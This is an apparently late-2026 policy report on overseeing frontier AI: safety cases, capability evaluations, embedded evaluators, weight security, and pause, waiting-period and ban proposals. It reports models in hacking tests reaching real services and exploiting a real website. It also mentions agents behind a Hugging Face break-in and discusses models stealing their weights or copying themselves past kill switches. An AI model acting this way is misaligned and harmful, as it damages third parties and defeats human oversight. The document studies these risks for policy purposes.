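In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to make a safety case before they continue a frontier training run. This would move the check much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's own staff are using could also sabotage its successor.

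A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, since it has to cover abilities the model does not have yet. A company could limit each case to a short stretch of training, then pause training and update the case. If the same company also approves the case, it may accept weak evidence rather than delay its own work.

### What other hazardous industries have

Nuclear engineers can give better risk estimates in their safety cases. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and gave each a probability. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If both pumps use the same power supply, the chance may be far higher, so engineers look for shared causes. They can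 make these estimates because they know a reactor's parts and have long records of how pumps fail.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods have limited use for frontier AI. The methods work when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, but a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide its errors. One adaptation of the nuclear method places risk in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them, instead of calculating an exact probability. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

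*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) compares AI practice with established risk management at every stage, from planning to reducing the risk. It finds problems at the first stage, where a developer is supposed to say what its product is for. The maker of a medical device can do that, but a frontier model has countless uses, and its capabilities depend on the user's prompts and the tools attached to it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

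Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by cause: scientists disagree on the answer, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but do it badly. Companies could fix the third kind now by copying other industries. Extinction risk mostly involves disagreements over the science, and better procedures cannot supply the missing accident records.

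### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something that would make a disaster possible, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Testers work out which skills an attacker or a rogue AI would need, then write tasks that require those skills and have checkable results. They give the model tools and repeated attempts, and often compare its score with human experts' scores. Ideally they test a version that does not refuse requests, since refusals hide what the model can do.

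In 2024, the US and UK governments ran their first joint evaluation of this kind, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

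A model that succeeds at a task has the capability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, new tools or further training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Few outsiders get the access needed to test a model's final version and train it further. ARC would have had to do both before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

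Other evaluations examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and their results are even harder to apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure these evaluations reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can affect the outcome.

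Testing can also be dangerous. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı* reports that OpenAI disclosed two hacking evaluations, run by outside organizations, in which its models went beyond the test. In AISI's test, a model that was allowed to use the internet interacted with real services outside its task. In a test by the security company Irregular, the simulated target had the same address as a real website, and a configuration error let the model reach the real site. The model took the site for part of the exercise and exploited a basic weakness in it. A more capable model could do much more damage through the same mistake, so testers need containment as good as the developer's.

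### Auditing the company

Auditors examine the company as well as its models. They can check whether monitors cover every internal use, whether staff ran the tests they reported, and whether the evidence in a risk report supports its conclusions. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Many speakers wanted outsiders who probe AI systems to have legal protection like that of researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software.

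An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. The reviewers still had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith. That assumption may have been reasonable for a pilot, but it would not protect against a company that wanted to deceive its auditors.

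A year later, METR got much deeper access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

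ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. Withholding the details also means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

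### Incident reports, whistleblowers and stolen models

Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. For existential threats, near misses are the only accidents anyone can learn from, so a reporting system that records only damage would leave out the most useful cases. A reporting system would also need reports from people outside the company whose AI was involved. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the Hugging Face break-in at first, because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

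The definition of an incident also matters. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and Bonta may be using the phrase more loosely than safety researchers do. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell whether a company with 80 incidents is less safe than one with five or better at noticing them.

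Employees may know things that aren't in any log, such as that a manager skipped a test to meet a deadline, but they have a lot to lose by speaking. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, were lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that they believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

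Whoever is right, employees will probably talk less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Whistleblower protection would need to specify whom they may tell, such as a regulator or an evaluator, and forbid the company from punishing them for it. The company could still act against someone who sold its secrets to a competitor.

Security for model weights protects the other safeguards. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitors. The thief could be a foreign government, an employee, or the model itself if it gained access to the servers that store its weights. Companies can restrict who may read the weights and limit how much data leaves those servers. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so copying it would take 200 days at a limit of 10 gigabytes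 a day. That would give security staff time to notice, though a thief could shorten the time by compressing the file.

Outside specialists can reveal weaknesses by attempting a theft. If they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Giving inspectors access also creates new targets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models.

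### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company should have a team of them. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

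Anthropic committed to the idea in the essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. At the end of the month, both companies joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in a voluntary White House accord. It included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. This promise is weaker because an external auditor need not work inside the company.

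Negotiations over the details were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic later became more open. By December, both companies had agreements with evaluators. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. It draws on the Reuters article, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

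| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with other staff |
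| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |

Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a non-profit research group, is to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is to study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

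The limits on conversations with OpenAI's staff are especially damaging. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo can also publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

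Anthropic's terms are better, but six people have a lot to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six cannot audit a whole frontier company, and that large banks get rotating teams of examiners. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can give orders, while METR can only publish what it finds.

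Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, rejects the whole idea. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he compared it to expecting cult members to report objectively on their own cult. He wants regulators to make companies disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing instead. That would let critics with different views examine the same facts. But disclosure could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner, and a description of the training data would not show whether the company's monitors were working at a given time.

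Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, supports the objection by tracing evaluators' staff and funding. Many evaluation groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk from AI one of its main causes. They also share people. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and both groups now assess OpenAI. Hiring several evaluators protects less against error if they have the same background and assumptions.

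The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, came closest to answering McGraw, though it was not writing in response. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for several evaluators with different viewpoints, protection from retaliation, and access similar to that of senior staff. Like McGraw, the Forum wants companies to be more transparent to the public, but it sees embedded evaluators as an addition to transparency.

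OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is hard to reconcile with the rule on other business. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR's record is more reassuring. Its staff published the view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and said that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. People behaving like members of a cult would be very unlikely to do that. METR's staff could still share Anthropic's mistaken assumptions without knowing it, and rules about money can't resolve that part of McGraw's objection.

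Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who inspects them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators. The Forum's conditions would protect an evaluator's funding after an unflattering report, but they would not stop a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

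## Slowing, pausing or banning development

Inspectors may find a problem in an AI system that nobody knows how to fix. Several proposals would slow or stop work on more capable AI to give researchers time to solve such problems. People often call all of these proposals a "pause", but they differ in which work would stop, for how long, and what would allow it to resume.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
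|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing, but capabilities would grow more slowly | As long as safety work lags behind | Safety work catches up |
| Waiting period | A new model's work on more capable successors | 60 to 90 days for each model | The days run out, unless an agency extends them |
| Hardwired pause | Training of new frontier models | About ten years | The agreed term ends, or cheating becomes too easy |
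| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI above a set level of ability | Permanently, or until certain conditions hold | Nothing, in a US bill; scientific consensus and public support, in a 2025 statement |

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The term comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from late July 2026. In it, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

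Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, and researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous systems. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the Hugging Face attackers but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

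His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would help, since some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model.

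Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". METR's study of Anthropic illustrates his point. Its estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic would have broken a law that let AI at most double the speed of progress.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a version of pacing that would not require a single measure of progress. The government would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If a company exceeded that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation, and they are not certain that pacing is worth its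 downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require companies to pace development with very little setup. Both may be right, because the government would need far less information from inside the companies to order a general slowdown than to single out the riskiest research.

### A waiting period for new models

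On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. No one could use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable until after a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

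In the earlier example, building times start at twelve months and halve with each successor, so the eighth successor arrives after about 24 months and all the later ones follow within three days. If each new model had to wait 90 days before working on the next, the eighth would arrive after about 45 months, and no more than about four a year could follow. The wait would set a minimum time between generations, though each model would still work faster than the one before.

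Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same example, a 14-day wait would delay the eighth successor by about three months, and up to 26 successors could follow each year. It would also be too short for an investigation like METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which a 90-day wait would allow.

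The proposal limits how often developers can start using a new model for research, but not how much more capable it can be than its predecessor. Developers could also keep using older models to work on the successor during the wait. A company might avoid the rule by continually updating one model, so a law would have to define when an updated model counts as new. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait. This exemption is sensible but hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it better at research.

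An OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* objects to broad limits on using AI to improve AI, which researchers have long done. He supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. Amodei's waiting period would restrict more, since a model would have to wait even if people supervised all of its research. But an evaluator can more easily check whether the waiting period has ended than whether human supervisors understand what a model is doing.

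Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator with enormous power, and that rules for large companies help those companies keep out competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. An agency that could extend the wait without limit could turn it into a pause, or use it against a company the government disliked. A maximum extension and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

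### The hardwired pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year in which nobody would defend such a short pause. Companies probably needed six months to prepare their next big models anyway. Chips would also keep improving, so companies could use the accumulated gains all at once when the pause ended. This problem, known as compute overhang, could replace gradual progress with a sudden jump that is harder to make safe.

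In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan for a much longer pause. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained this "hardwired pause" in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The pause would last about ten years and work by changing which chips the world produces.

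The United States and China would first agree to stop training new frontier models, provided each could verify the other's compliance. Governments would then halt production of chips that can train such models. They could do this because production depends on very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. ASML in turn depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

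Factories would switch to inference-only chips. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, while training means adjusting the model's weights. Training uses some operations that inference doesn't need, so engineers can build a chip that restricts those operations. They could also make the chip run only approved models, or even build one model's weights into the circuit. Mint explains that chips for a single model already exist but make little economic sense, because better models soon make the one on the chip obsolete. These chips would stay useful for much longer during a pause.

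Meanwhile, governments would register existing training chips and check that nobody used them for training. Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the training chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. This would reduce the compute overhang, because the stock of training chips would shrink instead of growing. Some training chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

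Capabilities could still improve during the pause. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that people can get much better results from an existing model by using more computation at inference, for example by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of success. Inference-only chips would make those attempts cheaper. When approving a model, governments would therefore have to leave some margin for improvements that users might later get from it.

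### Banning superintelligence

A ban would target the most dangerous kind of system rather than training in general. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not explain how to measure that consensus. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were closely divided over the pace of development, which suggests that researchers are far from agreement.

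The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

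The definition of superintelligence is difficult to apply. The sponsors describe it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary of the bill that also covers AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some would say existing models already meet that description. A regulator would also need to know before training ends whether a system will meet the definition, because an order to destroy a superintelligence is useful only if the system can't stop people from carrying it out. The bill's pause on advanced AI is therefore important, since it would take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence.

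The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Donald Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's launch that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Even if it passed, the bill would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

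*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, includes proposed treaty text for such an agreement. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had developed proper protection against its dangers. The paper starts from the argument that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, but it also covers what governments should do if the chance were only 10%. Supporters of such a long delay also need a way to limit research, because better training methods could eventually let someone build a forbidden system with far fewer chips.

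### Off switches and kill switches

Supporters of pauses and bans often talk about an "off switch" for AI, meaning the capacity to halt dangerous development. For this, governments need monitoring to find out who is training which AI systems, legal authority to order a halt, and technical means to enforce it. They could build this capacity without deciding to use it, and the July 2026 employee statement asked for help with tools of this kind.

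A kill switch is much narrower than a pause or ban on development, since it shuts down one deployed system. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the weakness behind the order in competitors' systems, so the shutdown worked but did not remove the danger. It would not have worked on a stolen copy of a model, or on an agent that had copied itself to other computers.

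The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency shutdown authority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that enforcement would fall to a single official at the Commerce Department and that the bill would permanently override state laws. If that official did nothing, nobody else could enforce the bill.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, concludes in *Building the Pause Button* that part of an off switch already exists. It reports that ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. But disabling those machines would stop only the production of new chips, and existing data centres could go on training models for years.

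Governments could also lose their current capacity to intervene. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how this might happen and how hard each change would be to reverse. If chip production spread to many countries, or developers learned to train models across many separate sites, governments would struggle to regain control. The paper rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. The risk of losing this capacity is a strong reason to build an off switch early, even for people who doubt that anyone should use it soon.

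### Would rivals stop?

A company that slows down alone could lose customers and influence without making the world safer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that each AI company can slow itself but not the others, and that investors have bet heavily on speed. It cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

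Anthropic accepted some competitive disadvantage when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times reports that the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that applied to all of them would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, so a waiting period makes more sense as a legal requirement than as a voluntary promise.

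Dario Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states such as China to build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about China and how much from his belief that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are too great to delay.

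China might also slow down if the United States did. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, but they would be about 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances. They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies held back each release for another six months, the material Chinese companies learn from would be six months older, so the gap might hardly change.

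Pacing and waiting periods would give up more of the lead. Under a waiting period, a company could sell a new model immediately but not use it for its own capability research, while Chinese companies could start learning from it right away. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, under limits on computing power or automated research. This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would let China win, but it does not support a ten-year American pause without China, because Chinese researchers could keep making progress of their own after they had nothing left to copy. Fithian and Holliday's full ten-year plan therefore assumes that both countries take part.

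*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two rivals to examine whether such an agreement would last. Each rival can join a pause, pay to monitor the other, cheat in secret and respond to cheating. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperation. But if computing power keeps growing, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last for only 18.9 months, though that number depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast. The example still shows why the hardwired pause would restrict chip production instead of relying on a promise not to train.

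*AI Breakout Time* borrows a way to design the limits from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restricted Iran's equipment so that building a bomb would take long enough for other countries to notice and react. Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. If a similar run takes five months on 100,000 chips, a country with only 25,000 chips would need about 20 months. If inspectors took six months to detect cheating, other governments would still have 14 months to respond. The Iran agreement later collapsed, but *AI Breakout Time* attributes this to politics rather than to the equipment restrictions.

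Trust is scarce even among people who want a slowdown. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's later six-week delay is some evidence that he was wrong, but a delay by one company is much less than a global agreement.

### How much surveillance would enforcement need?

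On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

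Whether Hodak or the hardwired-pause researchers are right depends mostly on how small a training run inspectors have to catch. The researchers concede in Mint that a small run on one computer may be impossible to detect. But to go significantly beyond Astra, someone would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while hiding their purpose. Buying that many chips also leaves sales and tax records. At this scale, inspectors could monitor chip factories and large data centres and leave personal computers alone. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause on today's largest runs.

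Inspectors would still have to know what the chips in a registered data centre are doing. Inference is legal during the pause and training is not, and a cheater could hide one behind the other. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three methods, at least one of which would have to work well:

- The chips prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computation or memory, which leaves little room for secret training.
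- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that a training run keeps losing its progress.
- Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and compare the results, so that chips can hide less than 0.01% of their possible output for other purposes.

Fithian knew of no prototype that met any of these standards and expects the tools to take some time to become reliable. Until then, a pause would depend on counting chips and inspecting sites. These methods might catch a large project, but they would give two suspicious governments less confidence in each other than reliable tools would.

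A limit on research would be more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes automated checks of the code that chips run, and classifiers that would look for people using AI models for forbidden research. Companies already use similar classifiers for other kinds of misuse. But a few chips are enough for inference, so inspectors could have high confidence only if they monitored nearly all the relevant clusters. Hodak's case is much stronger here, because governments would be monitoring what people ask AI systems as well as what companies build. Pacing and waiting periods would also need close monitoring, but mainly of staff at a few companies.

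### Cheaper training

Any limit that relies on counting chips becomes harder to enforce as training gets more efficient. According to *Beyond Training*, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. If training Astra takes 100,000 chips today, the same trend would reduce that to about 11,000 after two years, 1,200 after four, 400 after five and two after ten.

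The trend would probably slow during a pause, because researchers often need large experiments to find better methods. Those two chips would also be enough only to train another Astra, and a more capable system would need more chips. Even so, the calculation shows why, according to the hardwired pause proposal, the length of the pause depends on progress in training efficiency. If that progress continued near its current rate, inspectors would eventually have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

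*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a size below which enforcement breaks down. *How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about chip tracking. It finds that cheaters could obtain chips more easily if they needed fewer, but it does not identify a size at which tracking fails completely. Governments could also track chip-making equipment, since nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. That would limit new supply but would not find a few hundred chips hidden years earlier.

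A permanent ban would be the hardest of these measures to maintain, because it would have to keep working even as training methods improve over decades. Pacing and waiting periods would be easier to maintain, since they only have to hold while the leading companies improve their safeguards. They could still fail if cheaper training let many new developers build frontier models.

### What people would give up

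Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about AI, many people could die because a long pause delayed cures. Hyperdimensional warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to block medical progress and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security.

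Supporters of a pause reply that people would keep the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy without further training. Hendrycks adds that frontier companies other than Google assign few people to healthcare because most of their revenue comes from coding. These points make the immediate loss from a pause smaller than it first seems, but some cures may depend on abilities that no current model has, and nobody knows how many.

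Suppose a ten-year pause lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. Around 600 million people will die over ten years at current rates, so if more capable AI would have saved more than 13% of them, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the pause lowered the risk by five points, that threshold would rise to two-thirds. These estimates count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

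The same calculation favours short delays. A 90-day waiting period postpones each benefit by a few months at first, although the delays add up over several generations of AI systems. A permanent ban would give up whatever only superintelligence could provide, even if researchers later learned to build it safely. The October 2025 statement would allow the ban to end, but this avoids the loss only if scientists can recognise an adequate solution when they have one.

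## Is an adequate solution known?

An adequate solution would be a set of safeguards that keeps existential risk acceptably low for systems more capable than today's, with evidence beforehand that it will do so. Some people who build and test frontier AI think careful work can produce one. Others think nobody is close, and a few think nobody ever will be. They disagree partly because they hold safeguards to different standards.

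### What adequacy requires

To be adequate, a set of safeguards has to meet four requirements:

- It works on systems stronger than any that people have tested.
- Evidence shows that it works before anyone has to rely on it.
- Every developer that could build a dangerous system adopts it.
- It keeps working as models, companies and attackers change.

Suppose five companies could build such a system, and good safeguards reduce each one's chance of causing an existential catastrophe to 0.1% a year. The total risk is then about 0.5% a year. If one company skips the safeguards and its risk is 10% a year, the total rises to 10.4%, nearly all of it from that company. Even 0.5% a year adds up to 22% over fifty years, so the safeguards would have to keep getting better.

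Someone who says there is no solution could mean that a solution is not known, not shown to work, not adopted, or impossible. In medicine, for example, some diseases have no candidate drug (not known), some have a promising drug that no trial has proven to work (not shown), and some have a proven drug that many patients don't take (not adopted). There might also be diseases that no drug could ever cure (impossible). Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a proof that people could in principle control a superintelligence would refute the claim that a solution is impossible, but it would not give anyone a method.

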